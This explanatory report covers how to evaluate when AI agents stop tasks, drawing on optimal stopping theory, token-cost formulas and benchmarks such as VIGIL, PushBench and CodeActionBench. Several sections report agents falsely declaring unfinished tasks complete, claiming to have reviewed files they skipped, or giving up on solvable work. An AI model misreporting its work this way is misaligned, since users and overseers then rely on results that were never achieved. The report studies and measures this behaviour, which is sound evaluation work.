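# Evaluating whether AI agents stop tasks at the right time

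## What an agent's decision to stop is, and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in repeated steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web search and reading what they return. An agent can always take another step, so the agent or the software around it has to decide when the work is over, whereas a chatbot's answer ends when its text ends. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, notes that an agent that never stops wastes calls and can compound risk, while one that stops too early gives an unsupported intermediate result as its final answer.

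### The agent loop

Suppose a user reports that a scheduling program crashes on 29 February and asks a coding agent to fix it. The model reads the report and issues a command to search the code for the function that checks dates. The harness, the software that runs the model's tools and sets its limits, executes the command and adds the output to what the model reads next. The model then edits the function so that every fourth year counts as a leap year, and runs the project's tests, which pass.

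At this point the agent can submit its patch or write one more test, for the year 2100, which is divisible by four but is not a leap year. If it writes the test, it will find a fault and go through the loop again. A run is everything from the first command to the submission. After every step of a run, the agent either stops or continues, though people usually don't notice this choice because the agent makes it just by issuing another command.

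### Who ends a run

The agent can end a run, a stopping rule in the harness can end it, or a budget limit can.

An agent can end a run only if the harness treats some part of the model's output as a stop. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) surveyed 17 widely used agent frameworks, the libraries from which developers build harnesses, and found that 13 rely on a signal from the model in ordinary use. Some frameworks provide a special tool for handing in the final answer, and a few look for a fixed phrase in the text. In many, the run ends when the model replies without calling a tool. Three others compute the stop in their own code, and the documentation for the last one doesn't make clear which approach it uses. Wang, Wang and Wu chose the frameworks for coverage rather than sampling them, so the count shows that relying on the model's signal is a common design but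 doesn't measure its market share.

If a harness ends a run whenever the model replies without a tool call, a model that pauses to describe its plan is treated as having stopped. When Wang and colleagues ran agents under this convention, 45.5% of the runs stalled because the agent replied with text when it needed to act. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, gives such runs the same status as completed tasks, although its code also has a status for stuck agents. A log status of "finished" is therefore weak evidence that the agent judged its task to be done.

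A stopping rule ends a run using only what the agent or the harness has observed up to that point. For example, a coding agent might submit its patch as soon as its own tests have passed twice with no change to the patch between passes. A rule can also check several signals in order, starting with those that take the least compute. The harness in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) checks such signals before requesting a judgement of the answer's quality, and it has an unconditional fail-safe that ends the run if nothing else does.

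The harness can also prevent an agent from stopping. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the harness returns control to the agent, up to three times per claim, if the agent tries to finish without a certificate that its final claim has survived checking. In Liu's design, the agent is asked to link each required claim to a recorded tool result, and a deterministic check then returns "complete" or "continue".

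Budget limits cap an agent's steps, time, money or tokens (the units of text in which providers count and bill model input and output), regardless of the state of the work. Wang and colleagues list default caps ranging from 5 iterations in Semantic Kernel, a Microsoft agent framework, to 500 in OpenHands. They class such a cap as a backstop that gives no evidence that the task is complete.

One harness often contains all of these. *An LLM-Orchestrated Agent for Directional-Coupler Design with Self-Consistent Eigenmode and FDTD Validation* (2026) describes an agent that designs an optical component by trying one gap width after another. The search ends when a convergence test in the code succeeds, when it reaches its iteration cap, when a guard detects that the error is oscillating or overshooting, or when the model declines to propose another gap. Even when the model declines, it only proposes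 the stop, and ordinary code decides which design to return. In the paper's representative runs, either the cap or the model's refusal ended the search. An evaluator has to distinguish these two cases, because a run that hit its cap shows only that the agent had not stopped by then.

### Four errors

An agent can declare an unfinished task done. Wang and colleagues give an example from a telecom benchmark, where an agent had to repair a phone's data connection. The measured speed was 27.5 megabits per second and the task required at least 200, yet the agent called the tool that signals completion and the run ended.

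An agent can also give up on a solvable task, reporting failure or handing in partial work when a reasonable amount of further effort would have succeeded. The result may be no better or worse than when an agent falsely declares success, but a user who is told that a program could not be fixed knows to try again, while one who is told it was fixed may ship it.

An agent stops too late when it keeps working after the task is done. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated house that switches on a lamp as instructed, then keeps walking around because it has not recognised that the task is complete. Coding agents similarly continue with extra tests and cleanup, which costs money and occasionally breaks a correct patch.

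Finally, an agent can keep working when it cannot succeed, such as by repeatedly querying a database for a record it does not hold. It may do this even when it recognises the problem. The agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) could tell that their search results were useless, but the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters mostly did not stop in response.

An agent can mistime a stop in two ways. It stops prematurely if further work was still worth the time and resources it was expected to take, and it overruns if it keeps working after that is no longer true. Both faults are judged by what the agent could know at the time, so an agent that runs one quick test on a patch that is already correct has not overrun. Honesty is separate from timing. An agent that falsely claims success on an impossible task may still have stopped at a sensible moment.

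### What a final score hides

Most benchmarks for coding agents determine whether the agent solved the task by running hidden tests, which the agent never sees. The four runs below are invented, and all concern the leap-year repair. In run C only, the repair depends on a data file that the user forgot to upload and the agent cannot obtain.

| Run | What the agent did | Final score | What a different stop would have changed |
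|---|---|---|---|
| A | Had a correct patch at step 12, tested it again, submitted at step 14 | 1 | Almost nothing |
| B | Had the same correct patch at step 12, submitted it unchanged at step 60 | 1 | Stopping at step 14 would have saved 46 steps |
| C | Reported at step 15 that the file was missing | 0 | More work would only have added cost |
| D | Declared the task done at step 15 with the year 2100 still wrong | 0 | A few more steps would have produced a correct patch |

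Runs A and C stopped well and runs B and D stopped badly, but A scored the same as B, and C the same as D. An evaluator who also counts steps can tell A from B, but not C from D, which took the same number of steps. The remaining errors would not change the scores either. Run C would still have scored 0 if its agent had searched for the missing file until its budget ran out, and so would run D if its agent had announced at step 15 that it could not find the fault.

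VIGIL, a framework by Chen and colleagues, places agents in simulated houses and requires each one to end with a report on the state of the task. It scores separately whether the house reached the required state and whether the agent also reported that state correctly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes, but they both reached it and reported it correctly in 37.1% and 17.4%. If VIGIL had scored only the state of the house, the models would have looked almost equal. A single combined score would have shown the 19.7-point difference, but not whether it came from doing the task or from reporting on it at the end.

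### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

Computer scientists studied a version of this problem long before language models. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) imagined a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects come into view from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and the robot must classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right, but a late answer is useless. The time available for each object varies widely, so a procedure that needs a fixed amount of time suits the robot badly.

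Dean and Boddy proposed what they named anytime algorithms. Such an algorithm can pause and resume at negligible cost, it returns some answer whenever anyone interrupts it, and its answers improve in a well-behaved way as it runs. A performance profile describes that improvement: it plots the quality of the current result, q(t), against the time spent, t. Dean and Boddy distinguished several shapes:

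- One-shot: q(t) is 0 until some moment and then jumps to a fixed value, as with a calculation that is useless until it finishes.
- Linear: q(t) rises at a constant rate, either without limit or up to a ceiling.
- Diminishing returns: q(t) keeps rising, but its slope never increases, so each further second adds no more than the second before it.

The curve's shape determines how the robot should divide its time. If several objects are on the belt and returns diminish, the robot should next spend time on the object whose curve is currently steepest. Dean and Boddy also derived a rule for when to stop thinking. If only the total time spent thinking and acting matters, the robot should keep thinking as long as another second of thought shortens the action by more than a second, and then act.

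Zilberstein (1996) surveyed work on controlling anytime algorithms in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*. The survey describes their use in fields such as real-time diagnosis and mobile robots, where computing the best possible answer is infeasible or not worth the money. *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving* (1996) covers algorithms whose progress varies from run to run, so that a monitor has to watch each run and decide when to stop it. The method takes into account that the monitor can only estimate the quality of the current solution and that monitoring itself uses resources.

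A coding agent resembles an anytime algorithm because it has a current patch after every edit, which the harness could submit at any moment. The resemblance is weaker within a single run, because quality doesn't improve with diminishing returns. Judged by hidden tests, the run scores 0 while its patch is wrong and 1 once it is right. Averaging over many runs gives a smooth curve with diminishing returns, but a cutoff chosen from that curve will still end some runs just before their patches become correct.

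The quality of an agent's work can also fall after it has risen. Dean and Boddy mostly assumed that more time never hurts, but they discussed two exceptions: thinking can use up the time needed for acting, and the world can change and make earlier observations obsolete. A coding agent adds a third, because it keeps editing the patch it will submit, so a later edit can make it worse. Keeping the best patch so far would solve this if the agent knew which patch was best, but it can judge only by its own tests, and each test run uses more resources.

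### The missing half of the comparison

The last column of the table above was easy to fill in because the runs were invented. To judge a real stop, an evaluator needs to know what would have happened if the agent had continued, and a single run shows only one of the two outcomes. In the telecom example, Wang and colleagues mark "continue" as the correct decision because the connection was plainly too slow, but they do not claim that the agent would have repaired it by continuing. The agent's declaration was therefore false, but whether more work would have been worthwhile remains unknown.

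Late stops are easier to examine than early ones. In a run of 60 steps, an evaluator can go back and score the state of the work at step 14, but a run that ended at step 15 has no record of what would have happened next. Two continuations from the same checkpoint (a saved point from which work can resume) may end in a success and a failure, because models usually choose their output partly at random. The evaluator therefore needs the probability of success, since a single lucky continuation does not prove that the stop was a mistake.

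Researchers investigate the missing half in four ways. They can build tasks with a known stopping point, as in *Push Your Agent* (2026), where the agent must deliver a target number of items and a checker counts the valid ones, revealing both stopping short and claiming too much. They can look for earlier stopping points in recorded runs. For example, *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) scores a coding agent's intermediate patches with hidden tests. They can use forced continuation, making an agent keep working after it has chosen to stop, to see what the extra work achieves. And they can change the evidence or the deadline to see whether the agent stops at a different point, because, as *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* points out, an agent that ignores its evidence and answers at a known deadline can succeed just as often as one that stops for good reason.

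## Weighing further work against its cost in tokens and time

An agent stops at the right time if the improvement it could expect from further work is worth no more than the tokens and time that work would use. This makes the decision an optimal stopping problem, in which each further step of an uncertain process uses resources and someone has to choose when to stop and accept the current result. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) sets up the problem for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The same mathematics applies to an agent that uses tools.

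### The stopping rule

After step t, the agent should stop if

V · q(t) ≥ W(t)

where W(t), the continuation value, is

W(t) = E( max{ V · q(t+1), W(t+1) } − k(t+1) )

- V is the value of a successful task in money.
- q(t) is the probability that the result at step t is a success, given everything observed so far.
- k(t+1) is the cost of the next step.
- E is the average over everything the next step might turn up, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

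The formula for W(t) includes W(t+1) because the agent will face the same choice after the next step, and the maximum means it will then take the better option. One calculates W backwards from the budget limit, where the agent has to stop and its result is worth V · q. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) proves the same rule for a researcher deciding whether to run one more experiment. In practice nobody knows q or W exactly, so agents and evaluators estimate them.

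### A worked example

Suppose the coding agent has a patch for the leap-year bug that is 80% likely to be right. One more round of tests and edits has a 10% chance of repairing the patch and a 3% chance of breaking it, which would raise the probability of success to 87%. A success is worth $20, the tokens for the round cost $0.80, and the agent will submit afterwards whatever happens. The agent should continue because the expected gain is 7% of $20, or $1.40, which exceeds the cost of the tokens.

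Now suppose the round takes 15 minutes and the user values the delay at 4 dollars an hour. That adds 1 dollar to the cost, which now exceeds the gain, so the agent should stop. If a success is worth 40 dollars, the gain doubles to 2.80 dollars and the agent should continue.

| Value of a success (dollars) | Cost of the round (dollars) | Value of stopping | Value of continuing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
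| 20 | 0.80, tokens only | 16.00 | 16.60 | Continue |
| 20 | 1.80, tokens and delay | 16.00 | 15.60 | Stop |
| 40 | 1.80, tokens and delay | 32.00 | 33.00 | Continue |

With the delay included, the two choices break even when a success is worth about $25.70. The patch and the tests are the same in every row, so an evaluator who doesn't know V and the price of the user's time can't tell whether stopping at this point was premature.

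The initial 80% doesn't affect the decision, because only the change in probability matters. An evaluator who counted repairs but ignored the 3% risk of damage would put the gain at 2 dollars and get the second row wrong.

### Looking more than one step ahead

Comparing stopping now with taking exactly one more step fails when that step is useful only because it makes a later one possible. Suppose that two steps cost $0.50 each and that only the second raises the probability of success, by 10 percentage points on a $20 task. The first step might be writing a test for the year 2100, and the second running it and fixing any bugs it reveals. An agent that looks only one step ahead stops because the first step alone loses $0.50, even though the two steps together add $2 in expected value for $1.

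The continuation value can be higher still, because the agent may learn something along the way. Suppose the first step reveals whether the second will raise the probability of success by 20 points or do nothing, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The agent then pays for the second step only if it will help. This saves the second 0.50 dollars half the time, so the expected profit rises from 1 dollar to 1.25 dollars.

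An agent can safely decide whether to stop by considering only the next step if returns diminish, in Dean and Boddy's sense, and later steps don't take fewer tokens or less time. Under those conditions, if the next step isn't worth the tokens and time it takes, no later step will be. A single coding run doesn't have diminishing returns, so an evaluator can't justify an early stop just by showing that the next step would have achieved nothing.

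### Continuation value depends on the agent

Two agents may have the same patch, with the same 80% chance of being right, but only one of them should stop. One agent would next write a test for the year 2100, which has a real chance of finding a fault. The other should submit, because it would only rerun tests that have already passed, using more tokens and time.

*CASE* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer multiple-choice questions about long videos by choosing which passages to look at. The agent's search policy stays fixed. Whenever the agent proposes another passage, a separate controller either lets it look or makes it answer with the evidence it has. The paper defines the continuation value as the best this agent can expect if it keeps searching in its own way and stops sensibly later. The resources needed for the next step also vary, since the agent may ask for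 a few frames or a long stretch of video.

A weak agent can be right to stop early because it would have wasted the extra work, even where a better agent would have continued and succeeded. The fault in that case is in how the agent works, and telling it to persist would only use more tokens and time.

Du and colleagues also show why past spending should not affect the decision to stop or continue. It is part of the total cost either way, so it cancels when the two totals are subtracted. An agent that has spent 5 dollars on a patch has no more reason to continue than one that reached the same position for 50 cents, if the next steps cost the same.

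Du and colleagues trained their controller by letting the agents finish their searches and comparing the result of answering at each point with the best result available later in the same recording. That standard is too generous because an agent can't know in advance which later point will be best. Suppose its answer will be right at exactly one of two later points, each equally likely, and it can't tell which. Someone with the recording can always pick the right point, but the agent will pick it only half the time. Du and colleagues prove more generally that no rule without knowledge of the future can do better on average than choosing the best point afterwards.

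Looking ahead still improved the controller's results. Across 18 combinations of agent, model and benchmark, the controller saved an average of 54.6% of model tokens, while a version trained only to predict whether the current answer was correct saved 36.0% and was less accurate. The full controller's accuracy was 2.9 points higher than that of the unmodified runs, but this comparison favors early stopping because the controller also restricts the model's final answer to the listed options. When Du and colleagues applied the same restriction to the complete runs, stopping early lowered accuracy by 1.9 points.

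### Why a confidence threshold can fail

Many stopping rules end the work once the agent is confident enough in its current answer, say 90% sure. Ehab and colleagues prove that such a rule can do arbitrarily worse than the best stopping rule, even if the agent's confidence estimate is exactly right.

The proof uses two equally likely situations in which the current answer has the same small chance of being correct. In the good situation, one more token of reasoning makes the answer certainly correct. In the bad one, the model uses many more tokens and ends with a wrong answer. The best rule continues in the good situation and stops in the bad one. A confidence threshold can't distinguish them, so it either stops in both and misses the easy success, or continues in both and uses many tokens to reach a wrong answer in the bad one.

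To illustrate the size of the loss, suppose a success is worth $20, the current answer is right 1% of the time, and each token costs $2, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic short.

- The best rule earns 18 dollars in the good situation and 0.20 in the bad one, or 9.10 on average.
- A threshold that always stops earns 0.20.
- A threshold that always continues earns 18 dollars in the good situation, and if the bad one takes nine tokens it loses 18 there, for an average of zero.

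The best threshold therefore earns 0.20 where 9.10 was possible, a ratio of about 45. "Arbitrarily worse" refers to this ratio, which grows without limit as the initial chance of being right shrinks. The shortfall in money can never exceed the value of one success per task, because a threshold that always stops at once loses nothing.

A threshold can be the best possible rule under other conditions. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026), a model revises its answer repeatedly, and a single number between 0 and 1 describes the state of the answer. The best policy is to stop once that number passes a level that stays the same at every round. Unlike in the proof above, two answers with the same number have the same prospects. Whether a confidence threshold suits a given agent therefore depends on whether equal confidence goes with equal prospects, which evaluators can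 check on recorded runs.

Ehab and colleagues also built a stopping rule on their theory. They cut recorded chains of thought after every paragraph, made the model answer at each cut, and graded the answers. They then trained a small addition to the model to choose the stopping point that maximizes A − λL, where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the number of tokens, and λ is the price of a token divided by the value of a correct answer (V in this report).

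The experimental results support the theory less clearly than the proof does. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, the rule reached 71.1% accuracy with 3,671 tokens, while a confidence threshold built on the same architecture reached 70.8% with 4,272. With GPT-OSS-20B, the rule reached 82.7% accuracy with 2,189 tokens. FlashThink, an earlier method in which a second language model judges whether the reasoning suffices, did very slightly better, with 82.9% accuracy and 2,181 tokens.

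### Tools of unequal price

Agents can often choose between tools that differ in price, such as a free local search and a commercial database that charges per query. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2026) considers a harness that receives a list of tools ranked by relevance and has to decide how far down the list to go. The harness decides before any tool runs, so unlike an agent in the middle of a task, it has no tool results to base the decision on.

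Their rule is to acquire another tool if the expected rise in the task's value, divided by the tool's price, is at least λ, where λ is the amount of task value equivalent to one unit of price. If a success is worth 20 dollars and prices are in dollars, λ is 1/20, so a tool must be expected to raise the success rate by at least 5 percentage points for each dollar it costs.

Suppose tool X adds 10 points and costs $2.50, while tool Y adds 4 points and costs $0.20. X fails the test at 4 points per dollar, and Y passes at 20. A harness that can choose freely should therefore take only Y. A rule based on relevance alone cannot make that choice, because X has the higher score and the rule would take it whenever it took Y.

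The answer changes if the harness must take the tools in their ranked order. Acquiring X loses 0.50, but acquiring Y then gains 0.60, so acquiring both is 0.10 better than acquiring neither. Feng and colleagues' general condition for continuing is that the summed surplus is positive at some later point in the list. Looking only one tool ahead is a more severe problem when a task needs several tools together. If a refund requires both the order database and the payment database, the first adds nothing without the second, so a harness that looked one tool ahead would acquire neither.

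Feng and colleagues compared a policy trained on these payoffs with one that stopped when it predicted the agent had enough tools. In simulated customer service for a shop, the first policy did better in all ten settings they tried. A simple threshold on score divided by price, tuned to the data, stayed competitive when costs had less weight. Much of the benefit may therefore come simply from taking price into account.

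### What a step costs in tokens

A language model has no memory between calls, so at every step the harness sends it the task, its own earlier messages and all the tool results so far. The model reads a longer context at each step. Many providers cache the processed form of text they have already seen and charge much less for reading it again. A run therefore has at least three prices, for new input, cached input and output. Output is the most expensive because the model has to generate it token by token.

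Yang and colleagues price a coding run up to any given command with the formula

cost = Σ(P(t) − H(t)) + c · ΣH(t) + p · ΣO(t)

The sums run over all requests to the model up to that command. P(t) is the number of input tokens in request t, H(t) is the number of those that came from the cache, and O(t) is the number of output tokens. c is the price of a cached token and p is the price of an output token, both relative to the price of an uncached input token. Yang and colleagues set p to 4 and report results for c = 0.1 and c = 1 (no discount). They count a token as cached only if the run's own previous request could have put it in the cache. Otherwise a run would look cheaper just because other runs of the same task had used the same server.

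The formula shows how many tokens the needless steps in the earlier leap-year example would use. The agent submitted its patch at step 14 in run A and submitted the same patch at step 60 in run B. Suppose the first request holds 10,000 tokens. At each step, the agent writes 500 tokens, and its output and the tool's reply together add 2,000 tokens to the context.

| Cost in units of one uncached input token | Run A, 14 steps | Run B, 60 steps |
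|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 36,000 | 128,000 |
| Cached input, c = 0.1 | 28,600 | 401,200 |
| Output, p = 4 | 28,000 | 120,000 |
| Total | 92,600 | 649,200 |
| Total without a cache discount, c = 1 | 350,000 | 4,260,000 |

Run B took about four times as many steps but cost seven times as much, 1.95 dollars compared with 0.28, at 3 dollars per million uncached input tokens. Counting steps would therefore understate the overrun by an amount that depends on the cache discount.

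Each step also uses more units as the run goes on, rising from 7,400 at step 14 to 16,600 at step 60. Resources already used are irrelevant to the decision, as Du and colleagues showed, but a long history still counts against continuing because rereading it uses more tokens. An extra test that is worth running early in a run may therefore not be worth running later.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured such costs in practice. They ran eight models, all released in 2025, four times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only model whose costs they broke down in detail, cache reads were the largest cost in every phase, despite their low price per token. Validation and the closing phase of final checks, cleanup and summary made up 26% of its steps and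 came when the context was longest. Anthropic also charges for writing text into the cache, which Yang and colleagues' formula leaves out.

Costs varied widely even when the same model attempted the same task. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases runs of the same task differed by a factor of 30. One task can therefore give only a rough idea of k, the cost of further work. *Spending on AI Is Becoming Almost Impossible for Businesses to Budget* (Wall Street Journal, Hindustan Times) describes a task that Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, failed after nearly 1,000 steps and $14, while the pricier Gemini 3.1 Pro solved it in 85 steps for $1.

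Bai and colleagues also ranked the four runs of each task by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. The more expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. These results fit the idea that agents often keep working after it stops being useful, but they don't establish it, since a run may be expensive because the agent went wrong early and needed longer to recover.

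Agents are also poor at predicting their own token use. Bai and colleagues asked each model to inspect the task and estimate its token use before starting. The estimates had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and every model tended to guess too low. An agent that carried this bias into its stopping decisions would continue too often. Making the estimate cost more than twice as much as doing the task for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, but less than 6% as much for GPT-5.2.

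### Costs missing from the token bill

Agents use other resources besides tokens. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says the quality of an agent's output depends jointly on the underlying model, computing equipment, tokens and human labour. Feng and colleagues write that unnecessary tool use can also expose private data and create more opportunities for error.

The largest cost left out is often waiting time. The worked example's 4 dollars an hour suits a user who does something else while waiting. If a developer who costs 60 dollars an hour sits idle for the 15 minutes, the delay costs 15 dollars, and the extra round is worthwhile only if a success is worth more than about 226 dollars. If the same round runs overnight, the delay may cost nothing. With a hard deadline, V falls to zero once the time is up, as it did for Dean and Boddy's robot at the end of the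 conveyor belt.

Machine time can also be high when token use is low. A command that starts a 40-minute test suite takes few tokens, but it costs 2 dollars on a machine that rents for 3 dollars an hour. When Du and colleagues ran their controller live in the video experiments, token use fell by 54.5% and running time by 54.1%. The two may not fall together for coding agents that spend much of their time waiting for a compiler or a test suite.

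Someone also has to review the result. If a wrong patch takes up 10 dollars' worth of a reviewer's time, raising the probability of success reduces that expected loss as well as earning more of the 20 dollars. The round that raised the probability by 7 points is then worth 2.10 dollars instead of 1.40, so the agent should continue even though the round costs 1.80. But review can also be a reason to stop. Extra test files and cleanup make a patch longer, and one more minute of reading at 60 dollars an hour costs 1 dollar, which is more than the 0.80 spent on tokens.

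### Who decides what success is worth

V depends on who wants the task done. The leap-year repair may be worth a few dollars to the owner of a hobby project and thousands to a hospital that plans its shifts with the program. The agent usually knows neither V nor how much it has spent so far, though some experimenters tell it the price of a call. Benchmark designers don't know V either, because they can't foresee who will use their results.

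For this reason, many evaluators report cost and success separately. Yang and colleagues do so explicitly to avoid choosing one value of a solved task for everyone. They write that value as λ, which corresponds to V here. Ehab, Du and Feng and their colleagues instead use λ for the weight of cost.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to whole agents. They ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks, with 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. They note that agent evaluations rarely report what the agents cost. Their leaderboard plots accuracy against cost and marks the Pareto frontier, the agents that no other agent beats on one measure without losing on the other. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much, so the choice between them doesn't depend on V.

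When one agent succeeds more often but costs more, the better choice depends on how much a success is worth. Suppose one agent succeeds 60% of the time for 1 dollar a task and another 70% of the time for 4 dollars. The second is the better choice only if a success is worth more than 30 dollars. Readers can work this out from the separate success rates and costs, but not from a combined score, because whoever computed the score has already chosen a value for success.

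The combined score that Ehab and colleagues use to pick the best setting of each method can reward token savings that aren't worth the lost accuracy. On problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, their rule cut the reasoning of a model already trained for brevity from 4,359 tokens to 2,006, but accuracy fell from 44.4% to 36.9%. The score counts this as an improvement. At 10 dollars per million tokens, the rule saves about 2 cents per problem, which is worthwhile only if a correct answer is worth less than about 31 cents to the user.

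Price changes are another reason to report the figures separately. Kapoor and colleagues calculated costs from the prices of 24 September 2025, when a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also report token use and made the prices easy to replace, so that others can recalculate the costs when providers change their prices.

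## Testing whether agents recognise that a task is finished

In some tasks, a program can check whether the agent has finished, for example by checking whether a lamp is on or a folder has received three new emails. An evaluator can then judge whether the agent stopped at the right time without weighing whether more work would be worthwhile. The evaluator doesn't tell the agent whether it has succeeded, and scores whether it completed the task separately from whether it declared the task complete.

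| | Agent declares the task done | Agent doesn't declare the task done |
|---|---|---|
| Task finished | Correct declaration | Missed completion: the agent works on until its budget runs out, or wrongly reports failure |
| Task not finished | False declaration | The agent admits failure, or its budget runs out while it is still working |

A careful test counts runs where the agent admits it didn't finish separately from runs where it used up its budget. Runs where the agent stops without mentioning that its work is incomplete are harder to classify. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gives agents long but feasible file reviews and sorts the incomplete ones by whether the agent admitted skipping files, didn't mention it, or claimed to have covered everything. Agents that made the false claim were also more likely to miss defects the experimenters had planted.

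### Declaring success in a simulated house

The VIGIL framework of Chen and colleagues has 1,000 episodes in eight families of 125. In the simplest, the agent clicks on a named object or reports whether a microwave is open. In the hardest, it must clear an obstacle before it can reach and use the object. Step budgets range from 5 to 40. The agent sees only a first-person camera image, and VIGIL doesn't confirm that its actions worked, because an agent could otherwise report correctly just by repeating the confirmation. The agent's final report gives a status such as "success", "fail" or "open", and a fixed rule compares this with the hidden state of the house.

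VIGIL's W score is 1 if the house is in the required state when the episode ends, and 0 otherwise. The stricter B score is 1 only if the agent also ended the episode with a matching report. The average of W − B is therefore the share of episodes in which the agent finished the task but didn't report it correctly. False claims of success need a separate count, because W and B are both 0 in those episodes. The table below sorts the 1,000 episodes for five models, using Chen and colleagues' figures.

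| Model | Finished, reported correctly | Finished, not reported correctly | Not finished, claimed success | Not finished, no claim of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 564 | 13 | 225 | 198 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 371 | 33 | 353 | 243 |
| GPT-5.4 | 247 | 45 | 302 | 406 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 211 | 41 | 650 | 98 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 174 | 225 | 49 | 552 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and InternVL3.5-38B have similar B scores (21.1% and 17.4%) but opposite faults. Claude Sonnet 4 falsely claimed success in 650 episodes. InternVL did so in only 49, but it never reported on 201 of the 399 tasks it had finished.

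B is an imperfect measure of judgement because an honest "fail" scores 0, the same as a false "success". So an agent about to end an episode loses nothing by reporting success, except in the family where the correct report is a state such as "open" or "off". When Chen and colleagues rescored the recorded episodes as if every agent had ended by reporting success, InternVL's B rose from 17.4% to 29.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 56.4% to 45.8%, but only because "success" is always wrong in the family that requires a state. Its score in the other seven families would have risen slightly. A high B is therefore evidence of good judgement only if the agent also makes few false claims.

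When agents reported correctly, they did so an average of 0.9 to 1.9 steps after first reaching the goal, depending on the model. These averages leave out any agents that ran out of steps before they could report. More than half of InternVL's 225 missed or wrong reports came from the two families with a budget of only five steps. Chen and colleagues describe such agents as drifting after completion, since most of InternVL's actions after reaching the goal were navigation commands. With a longer budget, some of these episodes might have ended in a late report instead of none.

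For each of the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, between 65% and 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress. The agent may have misread the scene, or it may have reported success to end the episode, and its behaviour alone can't show which.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the faults were a side effect of agents getting stuck. After each action, they told the agents whether the object was out of reach or the path was blocked, but still did not tell them whether the task was finished. Gemini's W rose by 13.9 points and its B by 13.0, so it reported nearly all of the additional successes correctly. The share of episodes in which Claude Sonnet 4 made false reports fell by 23 points, but it more often ran out of steps without reporting, and its B rose by only 0.9 points. The wording of the prompt mattered less. Removing two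 warnings against unsupported claims changed B by at most 4.8 points in the 20 open-weight configurations they tested.

More recent models still make false declarations. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents control a simulated two-armed robot by writing code, with three attempts at each of 25 tasks. When an agent ended an attempt, it could state whether it had succeeded, and a hidden program checked the outcome.

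| Agent | Successes declared | Failures admitted | Failures declared as successes | Failures with no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | 54 of 55 | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own harness | 36 of 37 | 14 of 38 | 13 of 38 | 11 of 38 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 30 of 34 | 12 of 41 | 11 of 41 | 18 of 41 |

All three agents nearly always recognised success but were much less reliable at recognising failure. Every attempt that ended without a claim hit a limit on tool calls or physical time, so Lyu and colleagues don't count these attempts as wrong judgements. GPT-6 Astra's advantage may come partly from its harness, and 20 failures are too few to estimate its rate of false claims precisely.

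### Working until a count is reached

A task in PushBench, the benchmark from *Push Your Agent*, is finished when a verifier has accepted N different items. In the first set of tasks, the agent searches the code of three Python projects for items that fit a description. N is 10, 25, 50 or 100, and the step limit ranges from 30 to 180. Each item is fairly easy to find, so that a failure reflects poor persistence more than a lack of skill.

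PushBench records a false completion if the agent claims to be done before reaching N, and a premature stop if it gives up or turns to the user before reaching N. It counts every such stop as premature, regardless of what the remaining work would require or achieve.

The experimenters ran the same models under three kinds of control. The standard harness lets the agent stop whenever it likes. A gated harness refuses to end the run below N, unless the budget runs out. A tracking harness also remembers which items the agent has submitted and which search pages it has seen, filters out repeats and moves the agent on to new pages. With GPT-5.4, the share of the 36 tasks completed was:

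| Agent software | Standard | Gated | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own | 30.6% | 47.2% | 69.4% |
| LangGraph | 16.7% | 22.2% | 77.8% |

Under the standard LangGraph harness, GPT-5.4 stopped prematurely in 21 of the 36 runs. The gate prevented all such stops, but completed tasks rose only from 6 to 8. About three quarters of the agent's submissions under the gate were duplicates, so it mostly used the extra steps to repeat itself. Many of the early stops were wrong by PushBench's definition, even though more steps would have achieved little for that agent in that harness. In the benchmark's own software, the gate raised completed tasks from 11 to 17, so stopping early there had probably prevented the agent from completing some tasks.

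The second set of tasks consists of small jobs such as checking a data file or repairing a record. No model completed any of them with the standard or gated harness, but each model completed between 25% and 50% with the tracking harness. Outright false completions were rare. With the standard and gated harnesses, runs failed because the agent gave up or ran out of steps, and the gate made agents that would have given up run out of steps instead.

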